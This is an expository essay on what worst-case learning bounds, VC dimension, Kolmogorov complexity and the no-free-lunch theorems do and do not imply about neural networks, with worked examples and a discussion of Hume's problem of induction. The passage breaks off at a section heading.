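# Kolmogorov complexity and worst-case learning bounds: what they do and do not say about neural networks

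## What a learning bound states and what Kolmogorov complexity measures

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new ones. Some of its theorems guarantee that, with enough examples, the error on new data stays close to the error on the original examples. Others are impossibility results, which set a minimum error that no learner can beat. Algorithmic information theory, a related field that dates from the 1960s, measures the complexity of single objects, such as a file or a table of answers. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

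People have drawn broad conclusions about neural networks from worst-case learning bounds and Kolmogorov complexity. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts through repeated small corrections. Some people have concluded that a network with more weights than training examples should fail on new data, or that no machine could learn human-like intelligence from data. Most of the underlying theorems are correct, but whether these conclusions follow depends on which tasks and learners each theorem covers.

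### Training error, test error and one distribution

Suppose a program must learn to tell whether a photograph contains a cat. Its training sample is n photographs labeled with the right answers. A hypothesis is one rule from inputs to outputs, such as a network with its weights fixed, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from. A hypothesis's training error is the share of the training sample it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so practitioners estimate it on examples held out from training.

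The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's training error and its expected error on new data. A generalisation bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the training sample, this gap is at most a given number. Some bounds are vacuous, meaning they add nothing to what is already known. For example, an upper bound of 140% on a classifier's error is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

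In nearly all of the theory, "new" examples come from the same fixed probability distribution as the training examples, and every example is drawn independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, compare the training sample to a window through which the learner gets partial information about that distribution. Twenty frames from the same video would violate independence. A change of environment would violate the assumption of a fixed distribution, and no bound in this section covers that case. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

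### One hypothesis, then many

Suppose first that somebody fixes a single hypothesis before collecting any data. Each example then behaves like one toss of a biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the test error. The training error is the average of n tosses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

P( |training error − test error| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

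With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2 · exp(−5), or about 1.3%. So the measured error lies within five percentage points of the true error in nearly 99 samples out of 100. The formula does not depend on the distribution or on the complexity of the hypothesis, so it applies to a network with a billion weights just as it does to a one-line rule, provided that the network's weights were fixed before the sample was drawn.

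Learning violates that proviso because a learner picks its hypothesis after looking at the data, and picks it for doing well on them. If a thousand rules each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 62%. A learner that selects a rule with a perfect score will have a training error of zero and a test error of 50%.

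The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is at most 2|H| · exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the finite-class bound comes out. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

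gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

This is the simplest case of uniform convergence, in which training and test error are close for all hypotheses in a class at once. Because the bound covers all of them, it also covers whichever one the learner chooses. The bound depends on the class's size only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of hypotheses doubles one term under the square root.

A tighter bound holds when some rule in the class has zero test error and the learner returns a rule with no training errors. A rule with test error ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Zhao (2026) shows in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that the union bound then gives a test error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n. This bound has no square root because the argument only has to exclude rules with high test error and no training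 errors, and need not estimate every rule's error accurately.

Both versions are loose because the union bound adds up failure probabilities as if no two hypotheses ever failed on the same sample. Two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight fail on almost exactly the same samples, but the bound counts the probability of those failures twice.

### A hundred million models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, put numbers into the finite-class bound. They imagine a practitioner who has 100 million models to choose from and takes the one with the best score on 20,000 held-out examples. How much better can the winner look than it really is, at 99% confidence? Only one direction of error matters here, so ln(2/δ) shrinks to ln(1/δ):

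- ln(100,000,000) = 18.42
- ln(1/0.01) = 4.61
- (18.42 + 4.61) / (2 × 20,000) = 0.000576
- √0.000576 = 0.024

The gap is at most about 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues print "less than 3.4%", which is the result of dividing by 20,000 instead of 40,000. They appear to have dropped the 2 in their formula. Their statement is still true, and the difference doesn't affect their argument.

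The same formula gives 1.1 points for a single model and 3.2 for 10¹⁶ models, so searching over many models loosens the bound only a little. Goldblum and colleagues use this to explain an observation by Recht and co-workers, who collected fresh test data for two standard image benchmarks and found that the best models kept almost the same ranking. However, the bound requires the list of candidates to be fixed before the held-out data are used. If a researcher designs each model after seeing the last one's score, the count has to include every model the researcher could have designed, given any possible sequence of scores.

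The models in this example can be any size. Only the number of candidates matters, because training happened on other data. The bound becomes much looser when the same formula has to cover the training itself. A computer that stores each weight in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64d) networks with d weights, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the discretization trick. For a modest network with a million weights, ln|H| is then about 44 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is √444, roughly 21, or 2,100%. Reducing it to ten percentage points would take more than two billion examples.

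### Infinite classes: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting the rules in a class doesn't work when the class is infinite, such as all rules of the form "yes below the cut-off a, no above it", where a is any real number. Around 1970, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced this with counting the patterns of answers the class can produce on a finite set of inputs. The number of patterns is finite even when the class is infinite.

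The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible yes/no labelling. Rules that answer yes below a cut-off have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer on a single input but can never answer no to the lower of two inputs and yes to the higher. Rules that answer yes inside an interval have VC dimension 2, because they can produce every labelling of any two points but can never produce yes-no-yes on three. Rules that answer yes inside an upright rectangle in the plane have VC dimension 4.

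In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. The rules that classify x by the sign of sin(θx) have only one parameter, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points, however many there are.

Once the number of inputs exceeds the VC dimension, the number of achievable patterns grows only polynomially. For example, cut-off rules produce 21 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns on 20 inputs. Replacing |H| with the pattern count gives a bound on the gap of roughly the square root of d · ln(n/d) / n, where d is the VC dimension. For networks of simple on/off units, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order p · log p, where p is the number of weights. The resulting bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as weights, and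 many practical networks are trained on far fewer.

VC dimension depends on the worst-case set of possible inputs, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs at hand. Each input gets a random label, +1 or −1, and the score is the average of label times answer for the hypothesis that agrees best with those labels. The Rademacher complexity is the expected score over all random labellings. With two inputs, the cut-off rules can match three of the four equally likely labellings perfectly, for a score of 1. On the fourth, the best rule gets one label right and one wrong, for a score of 0, so the complexity is 3/4. A class with only one hypothesis has complexity 0, and a class that contains every function has complexity 1.

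The bound on the gap is small when the score is low and becomes vacuous as the score nears 1. Experimenters can probe the score directly with the random-label test, in which they train a network on labels assigned by coin toss.

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure sets of rules, not single rules. The lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) show this with an example. They take the class of cut-off rules, fix one table of coin tosses with a toss for each input, and reverse every rule's answer wherever the table has heads. Nobody would call any of the resulting rules simple. But the new class still has VC dimension 1 and the same Rademacher complexity, because its rules are exactly as similar to one another as the old ones were.

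### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of learnability, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. A class of functions is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a sample size large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a hypothesis with test error at most ε. The same sample size must suffice for every distribution of inputs and for every function in the class that could supply the true labels.

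Servedio explains that success can only be probable, because the sample may be extremely unrepresentative, and that the result can only be approximately correct, because rare cases may never appear in the sample.

Cut-off rules are again a small example. Suppose the learner returns any cut-off consistent with its n examples. Its error can exceed ε only if no example fell in a strip of probability ε just below the true cut-off, or none fell in such a strip just above it. Each of these events has probability at most exp(−εn), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5% error at 99% confidence, 106 examples are enough, whatever the distribution.

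In general, a class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The same is true of agnostic PAC learnability, which does not assume that some rule in the class is perfect and requires only an error close to that of the best rule in the class. Valiant originally also required the algorithm to run in reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave this requirement out of the definition and treat it separately, so "PAC learnable" may mean different things in different texts.

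### Kolmogorov complexity

Calling one particular rule simple requires a different kind of measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs x and stops. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of ten thousand ones has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first million binary digits of π also have very low complexity, though they look patternless. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

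The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, motivates it with the example of sending a file to a friend who already has a similar one, so that the sender only needs to transmit the differences. In learning, x can be 50,000 photographs and y their labels. A program made of a good classifier plus a list of its mistakes turns x into y, so K(y|x) is at most that program's length.

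The choice of language in the definition changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that the two complexities of every string differ by at most C. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) proves this using compilers. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. This program is longer only by the length of the compiler, which does not depend on x. The same argument works with the two languages swapped.

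But C can be large, and for a short string it can exceed everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that saying only that a string has complexity b is "not very meaningful". The theory describes how complexity grows as strings get longer.

Nor can anyone compute K. Suppose a program P did so. Then somebody could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, applies P to each, and prints the first one with complexity above a billion. This second program consists of P, a short loop and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write down. Unless P itself is enormous, the whole thing is far shorter than a billion bits. Yet it prints a string that, by construction, no program of under a billion bits can print. (If P is enormous, a larger number produces the same contradiction.)

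K can still be approximated from above. Any compressed file, together with its decompressor, is a program for the original, so their combined length is an upper limit on K. A longer search may find a shorter program, but no general method can determine when the shortest one has been found. Large lower limits can rarely be proved. By a theorem of Chaitin's, any consistent formal system such as set theory can prove "K(x) is greater than c" only up to some fixed c, which Shen puts at no more than roughly 100,000 bits for natural choices. The complexity of a sequence of a million coin tosses is almost surely above that, but the system cannot prove it. A researcher can therefore show that a trained network has a short description by compressing it, but can hardly ever show that it has none.

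Incompressible strings are nevertheless the rule, and a simple count proves it. There is one program of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, which makes fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of length at most n − k. Each program outputs at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n. So the share of them that some program compresses by k bits or more is less than

2^(n−k+1) / 2ⁿ = 2^(1−k)

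For k = 10 this is 1 string in 512, and for k = 20 about 1 in half a million. The count does not depend on the language, and it also holds for K(y|x), since for any given x each program still outputs at most one y. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the same result in terms of strings that resist compression: at least half of all strings of a given length cannot shrink by more than one bit, and at least three-quarters cannot shrink by more than two. It follows that no software can compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less, which Shen illustrates with an imaginary company's product.

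### What follows from an upper bound, and what from a lower one

The bound of 2,100% for the network with a million weights places the gap somewhere between zero and 2,100%, which is too wide a range to be informative. The real gap may be 2% or 40%, so the bound does not predict that the network will fail. Sutherland points out that, for bounds in general, perhaps nobody has yet proved a good enough one. For the same reason, a better bound for algorithm A than for algorithm B is not by itself evidence that A is the better algorithm.

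The meaning of a lower bound depends on the order of "for every" and "there is". The basic lower bound applies to a class of VC dimension d and a learner given at most d/2 examples. For every such learner there is a distribution, with labels that some rule in the class gets entirely right, on which the learner has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This distribution depends on the learner and the sample size. Reversing the order would give "there is a distribution on which every learner fails", which is false, because a learner that always outputs the correct rule for that distribution succeeds on it without any data.

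Worst-case results like these also imply nothing about a task chosen without reference to the learner, such as recognising cats. They hold for every task in a class, so the hardest task determines the bound. Whether recognising cats resembles that hardest task depends on properties of cat photographs that the bound does not describe.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) compares the PAC guarantee with the learning curves that practitioners plot, which show test error against number of examples for a single distribution. The PAC guarantee follows the upper envelope of the curves for all distributions, and the distribution with the highest error may differ from one sample size to the next.

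For a finite class of rules H, the worst-case envelope falls much more slowly than the learning curve for any single distribution. For any one distribution, let ε be the smallest non-zero test error of any rule in the class. The chance that some wrong rule is still consistent with n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. But the envelope uses the worst distribution for each n, and that distribution can change as n grows. At a hundred examples, it can be one where two rules differ on 1% of the inputs, and at ten thousand, one where they differ on 0.01%. The envelope therefore falls only like 1/n.

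A universal rate, unlike a PAC bound, allows its constants to depend on the distribution. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, when some rule in the class can get the labels right, every class of at least three rules has one of three best possible universal rates: exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Some classes that are not PAC learnable can be learned at an exponential rate. Lower bounds are harder to prove for universal rates because they require one distribution that stays difficult at every sample size. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) draws this contrast with PAC bounds for sellers who learn about buyers from data. Nobody knows the constants for a real distribution, so a universal rate gives no numerical bound for a particular sample. These results do show that a class that is slow to learn in the PAC sense may still be learned quickly on every fixed task.

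### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a neural network can learn a function raises at least three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Can the network represent the function with some setting of its weights? Do the data determine the function, at least approximately, among the candidates? Can an algorithm find it in a reasonable time? Zhao distinguishes these as approximation, generalisation and optimisation.

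Consider a parity function on 100 bits, which reports whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. A small network can represent any such function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, one for each choice of bits, so by the finite-class bound for perfect rules, about 1,480 examples suffice for 5% error at 99% confidence. The bound is loose here, since 107 uniformly random examples identify the function exactly with the same confidence. Given clean data, the elimination method for linear equations finds the function almost instantly. Knowing that a small network can represent the function and how many examples suffice doesn't tell us whether network training, which corrects weights gradually, can also find it quickly.

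The third answer changes for a pseudorandom function, which a computer can evaluate quickly from a short secret key but which no fast algorithm can tell from a random function. With a 128-bit key there are at most 2¹²⁸ candidates, and fewer than 1,900 examples determine the function to the same accuracy as before. A network of moderate size can represent it. Its Kolmogorov complexity is small because the key and a short program are enough to specify it. Yet if such functions exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can predict its values better than chance by any useful margin. Servedio traces this line of hardness results to work by Kearns and Valiant in the 1980s.

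Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish between these two cases, because its definition does not limit the running time of the program that prints the string or of the search for that program. VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the finite-class bound do not account for running time either. They concern how many examples a learner needs, assuming it can find a rule that fits them.

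## Random data cannot be learned: the no-free-lunch theorems

Most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and the same is true of most ways of labelling a set of inputs. The no-free-lunch theorems concern how learners perform on such labellings. David Wolpert's 1996 theorem is about a learner's average performance over all possible labellings, and the textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is about its worst case. People often cite these theorems to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm is possible and that every kind of problem needs a specially designed learner.

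### Wolpert's theorem: the average over all labellings

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves that all learners have the same error on unseen inputs, averaged over every possible labelling. With yes/no labels, that error is 50%.

An example with three inputs, a, b and c, shows why. Each input has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of a and b and guesses the label of c. The table compares a learner that repeats the label of b with one that always guesses 1.

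| a | b | c | Repeats b | Always guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | right |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. The rows come in pairs, such as the first two, that differ only in the label of c. A learner receives the same data in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible learners here (one of two guesses for each of four possible training samples), and the argument covers them all. It also works for any number of inputs, because for any unseen input, each labelling can be paired with the one that differs from it only on that input.

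Learners do not even differ in how often they do very well or very badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and uses the previous mornings to predict whether each bowl will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

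The theorem excludes inputs in the training sample, because a learner can look up their labels. It also depends on measuring error by counting mistakes. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert pointed out that learners differ on other measures, such as squared error. A learner that always answers ½ has a squared error of 0.25 on every labelling, whereas learners that answer 0 or 1 average 0.5 over all labellings.

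Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several algorithms on held-out data and keeping the best one, with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst. Averaged over all labellings, the two do equally well on unseen inputs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is hard to construct a labelling on which anti-cross-validation does better, though the theorem guarantees that such labellings exist.

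### The textbook theorem: a task for every learner to fail

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem is the lower bound from the previous section applied to the class of all labellings, whose VC dimension equals the number of inputs. Therefore, if a learner's training sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which its test error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Another learner makes no mistakes on that task.

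The proof uses Wolpert's averaging argument as a step:

1. Take 2m inputs, where m is the size of the training sample, and make them equally likely. The learner sees at most half of them.
2. Over all labellings of these inputs, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen ones on average. Its average test error is therefore at least 1/4.
3. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average, so the learner's expected error on that labelling is at least 1/4.
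4. An error that averages at least 1/4 and never exceeds 1 must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Otherwise the average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is exactly 1/4.

The smallest case has m = 1. Let a and b be equally likely and let c never occur. Suppose the learner sees one example and assigns its label to both a and b. Its error is 0% if a and b have the same label and 50% if they differ. The average over the four possible labelings is 25%, and the hard tasks are the two in which the labels differ. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the general proof in a form that a computer can check.

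The theorem's condition on sample size holds for every image classifier, because no collection of photographs contains even half of all possible images. But the hard task in the proof uses a uniform distribution over twice as many inputs as the learner has examples, and its labels need not follow any pattern. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for uneven input distributions with an upper limit on Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely the inputs spread. When a few inputs make up most of the probability, a learner can see most of its test inputs during training, and the original theorem no longer applies.

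### Labels that no short classifier can fit

Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Their proof relies on the fact that a good classifier can be used to compress labels.

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability to each of ten classes for every photograph. Arithmetic coding can then store the true labels, using about log₂(1/q) bits for a label to which the classifier gave probability q. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label with probability 1/10 takes 3.32 bits. Cross-entropy (CE), the usual training loss for classifiers, is the average of ln(1/q) over the examples. This is the average storage per label in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

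Anyone who has the photographs, the classifier and the coded labels can recover the true labels exactly. For n examples and a classifier p, this gives

K(labels | inputs) ≤ n · CE(p) / ln 2 + K(p) + 2 · log₂ K(p) + c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, the logarithmic term pays for joining the two parts into one program, and c is a small constant that depends on the language.

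Random labels hardly ever permit any saving. Writing out n labels from C classes takes n · log₂ C bits, and by the counting argument in the previous section very few labellings have a much shorter description. Combining this with the inequality above gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over uniformly random labels, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 · log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

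Take 50,000 random labels in ten classes and a classifier of 10,000 bits, at 99% confidence and ignoring c:

- length of the labels in full: 50,000 × log₂ 10 = 166,096 bits
- the bracket: 10,000 + 27 + 7 = 10,034 bits
- possible saving per label: 0.693 × 10,034 / 50,000 = 0.14 nats
- lowest possible cross-entropy: 2.30 − 0.14 = 2.16 nats

Without any learning, a classifier can achieve a loss of 2.30 nats by giving every class a probability of 10%. At a loss of 2.16 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true labels is about 11.5%. The same counting argument gives a looser limit on accuracy. A 10,000-bit classifier can get at most about 29% of these labels right, compared with 10% for guessing.

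These limits apply even to the training labels. They hold for all classifiers at once, so the learner gains nothing by choosing its classifier after seeing the labels. The limits depend on the classifier's length. A network with a million 64-bit weights may take 64 million bits to describe, and for ten classes the theorem doesn't constrain such a network until there are more than about 19 million examples. The network could therefore memorise the labels of all 50,000 examples in a smaller training set without violating the theorem. Memorising them doesn't help predict the labels of new inputs if those are random too.

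### Real labels do compress

The first inequality also gives a test of whether real labels are random. If a trained network and the coded labels together take up far fewer than n · log₂ C bits, the labels are very unlikely to have been drawn uniformly at random.

Goldblum and colleagues ran this test on tables of data from a public repository and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They kept the description of each network short by training only a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, which determined all the weights, and then rounding those numbers coarsely. They balanced the classes in the tables because labels that are 95% "no" can be compressed without any learning. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed labels were much shorter than the uncompressed labels.

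The test can show that a dataset's labels are regular, but failing it does not show that they are random. The code for the network and the decoder takes about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. Once this code counts towards the total, a two-class dataset with fewer than 20,000 examples cannot pass, however regular its labels are.

Goldblum and colleagues also compressed unlabeled data. The ordinary file compressor bzip2 reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. The same data took 837 megabytes after random shuffling, which means much of the saving came from the order of the text.

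Few people believe that reviews or photo labels are uniformly random, so rejecting that hypothesis adds little. The result for labels is more informative because the compressor was a trained network, which means that training found the regularity. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the same may not hold for all datasets and models. Public datasets are also probably more regular than average, since people have little reason to publish a prediction task that nobody can do.

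### Is the uniform average a neutral assumption?

Critics argue that counting every labelling equally is a very strong assumption, even though it may look like no assumption at all. If all labellings are equally likely, the labels of different inputs are independent coin tosses, and the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Goldblum and colleagues give the example that, after a sequence of one million 1s, the next element is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and co-workers, who concluded that the uniform distribution defines a universe in which learning is impossible. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners are equally good in it.

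Wolpert answers that he never advocated the uniform distribution and uses it only as a tool for comparing algorithms. He also argues that to choose an algorithm, it isn't enough to show that the real distribution is uneven. The example with three inputs shows that this second point is correct. Suppose that only the four labellings with an even number of 1s can occur. This is far from uniform, but a learner that has seen only the label of a has no information about the label of b or about that of c, so all learners still average 50%.

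Wolpert also averages over all possible distributions of tasks, and argues that as many favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B, so people who use A must show that the real world has one of the distributions that favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average weights all distributions equally, which needs a justification just as the first average did. They also see no reason to grant that an objective distribution generates learning tasks at all. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption and hasn't.

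Their objection to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular algorithm is good. Showing that requires an assumption about the tasks.

### A free lunch for simple labellings

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, assume that simple labellings are more likely. They use Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to labellings that shorter programs can produce, and prove that some learner has an expected error below 50% under this prior.

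Lattimore and Hutter's learner guesses 1 whenever all its training labels are 1. The labelling that is 1 everywhere has a very short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are. Labellings that are 1 throughout the training sample but not everywhere get a share that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For all other training samples, the learner can do at least as well as chance. Its advantage over chance may be tiny, and the proof requires the training sample to include all but a fixed number of the inputs. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

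They prove more about a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If the set of inputs is itself simple and the training sample is a small, randomly chosen part of it, the error on the rest is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the true labelling in bits) / (number of training examples)

With a true labelling of 5,000 bits and a million examples, this is 1%. It matters that the examples are chosen at random. For example, if the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary numbers and the label is the first digit, a learner given the first eight numbers in order gets only the label 0. The simplest consistent labelling is then probably 0 everywhere, which is wrong for the other eight. No computer can run this learner in general, because it would have to compute Kolmogorov complexity.

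Wolpert objects that such arguments merely assume a particular prior. Lattimore and Hutter would agree that the arguments assume simplicity, but they regard this bias as universal because it favours no particular kind of structure. The two sides therefore disagree about whether simplicity is special among the possible biases.

One reason for doubt is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe functions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0. But the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the three observations equally well and gives f(0) = 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and equally many of them give each of the 19 possible values of f(0),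 so the preference for f(x) = x has to come from something other than the data. Calling that function simpler is not enough to justify the preference, because any prior is a simplicity bias in some language that gives short names to the functions the prior considers likely.

The other difficulty arises even if everyone agrees on a language. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents an argument that originated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, one can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs a bit to which the first gave a probability of at most 50%. The resulting sequence is highly compressible, since its program is only slightly longer than the predictor's. The predictor still never does better than chance on it, although another predictor gets every bit right.

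So every learner that a computer can run fails on some compressible data. This weakens the inference from "real data are compressible" to "a learner that prefers simple rules will succeed". A learner needs to prefer the kinds of regularity that its tasks have. Goldblum and colleagues claim that neural networks do, and their compression results support this for the datasets they tried.

### How the theorems fit with generalisation bounds

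Wolpert's theorem is consistent with the bounds in the previous section, which hold for every distribution, because those bounds only limit the gap between training and test error. Suppose a learner chooses among 100 million rules using 20,000 examples with random yes/no labels. Every rule has a test error of about 50%. By the earlier calculation, the best training error is at least 47.6% with 99% probability. The gap is therefore small, even though the chosen rule predicts new labels no better than guessing.

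Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as a choice between two guarantees. A small class of rules protects against overfitting, where training error is low but test error is high, but not against underfitting, where even the training error is high. A very large class protects against underfitting but not overfitting. Without an assumption about the task, theory cannot rule out both.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more limited lesson from the theorems than Wolpert does. They conclude that no algorithm that takes only data as input can succeed in every case where another such algorithm succeeds. But many standard algorithms take a second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model: a class of rules, a prior, or a list of candidates. The user supplies the model, which contains the assumptions about the task. One can then prove that the algorithm does nearly as well as the model allows.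 The user must judge separately, for each application, whether the model suits the task.

Treating cross-validation and anti-cross-validation as equals is a mistake, even though Wolpert's average is the same for both. If the candidates are fixed rules and the held-out sample is large, then on any labelling cross-validation very probably picks a rule close to the best of them, and anti-cross-validation picks one close to the worst. Anti-cross-validation can therefore win only by a small margin, apart from rare unlucky samples. The averages are equal because an enormous number of patternless labellings, with tiny differences in both directions, offset the few labellings on which cross-validation wins by a lot. Someone who thinks those few include the tasks people care about has good reason to prefer cross-validation.

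### Hume's problem of induction

The question of why we should expect future tasks to have patterns is a version of a more general one that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. He argued that inferences from past to future assume that nature is uniform, and that only logic or experience could justify this assumption. Logic cannot rule out a future unlike the past, because such a future involves no contradiction. Appealing to the past success of these inferences is circular, because it already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

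Sterkenburg and Grünwald place the no-free-lunch theorems in the first half of Hume's argument. The theorems show that mathematics alone cannot establish that one learner will outperform another, because there are always possible tasks on which it doesn't. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that the theorems make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. Goldblum and colleagues' compression results are the same kind of evidence. The second half of Hume's argument applies to both, because the experience and the datasets all lie in the past.

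Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a theorem called "Meta-No Free Lunch". Suppose a learner has seen the complete labellings of many past tasks and must predict the next one. This is a learning problem in which each task is one input and its whole labelling is the answer, so the same counting applies. With three inputs per task, the next task has eight possible labellings, and all eight are consistent with any record of earlier tasks, even one in which every labelling was 1, 1, 1. If all sequences of tasks are equally likely, the record doesn't make any of the eight more likely than the others.

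The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each carry a fixed function from inputs to answers and die when they give a wrong answer. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if some functions were already more common than others in the initial population. In biology they plausibly were, since simple molecular mechanisms arise more easily than complicated ones.

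Sterkenburg and Grünwald try to narrow the problem using Elliott Sober's argument that Hume made a mistake about quantifiers. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug relies on assumptions about that drug and those patients, and other people can question and test them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this leaves a regress, because testing each assumption requires further assumptions.

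Ebtekar and colleagues compare predictors with one another and favour those that are easy to specify given the information already available. They don't try to show that the future will be regular. They prove that a predictor can beat their idealised method only to the extent that its program contains additional information about the data. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would beat it, but nobody can write that program now. The ideal method is incomputable, and its guarantee is only relative to other predictors, so it would do no better than chance if the labels were coin tosses.

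## Why a short rule that fits the data tends to keep fitting

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some preference among rules before it sees any data. One option is to prefer short rules. The Occam bound shows that if a rule with a short description fits the training data, then with high probability it does almost as well on new data. The bound is named after Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer simpler explanations, and many authors have treated the bound as a proof of that principle. The bound is correct, but several critics have argued that its proof has little to do with simplicity.

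### The theorem of 1987

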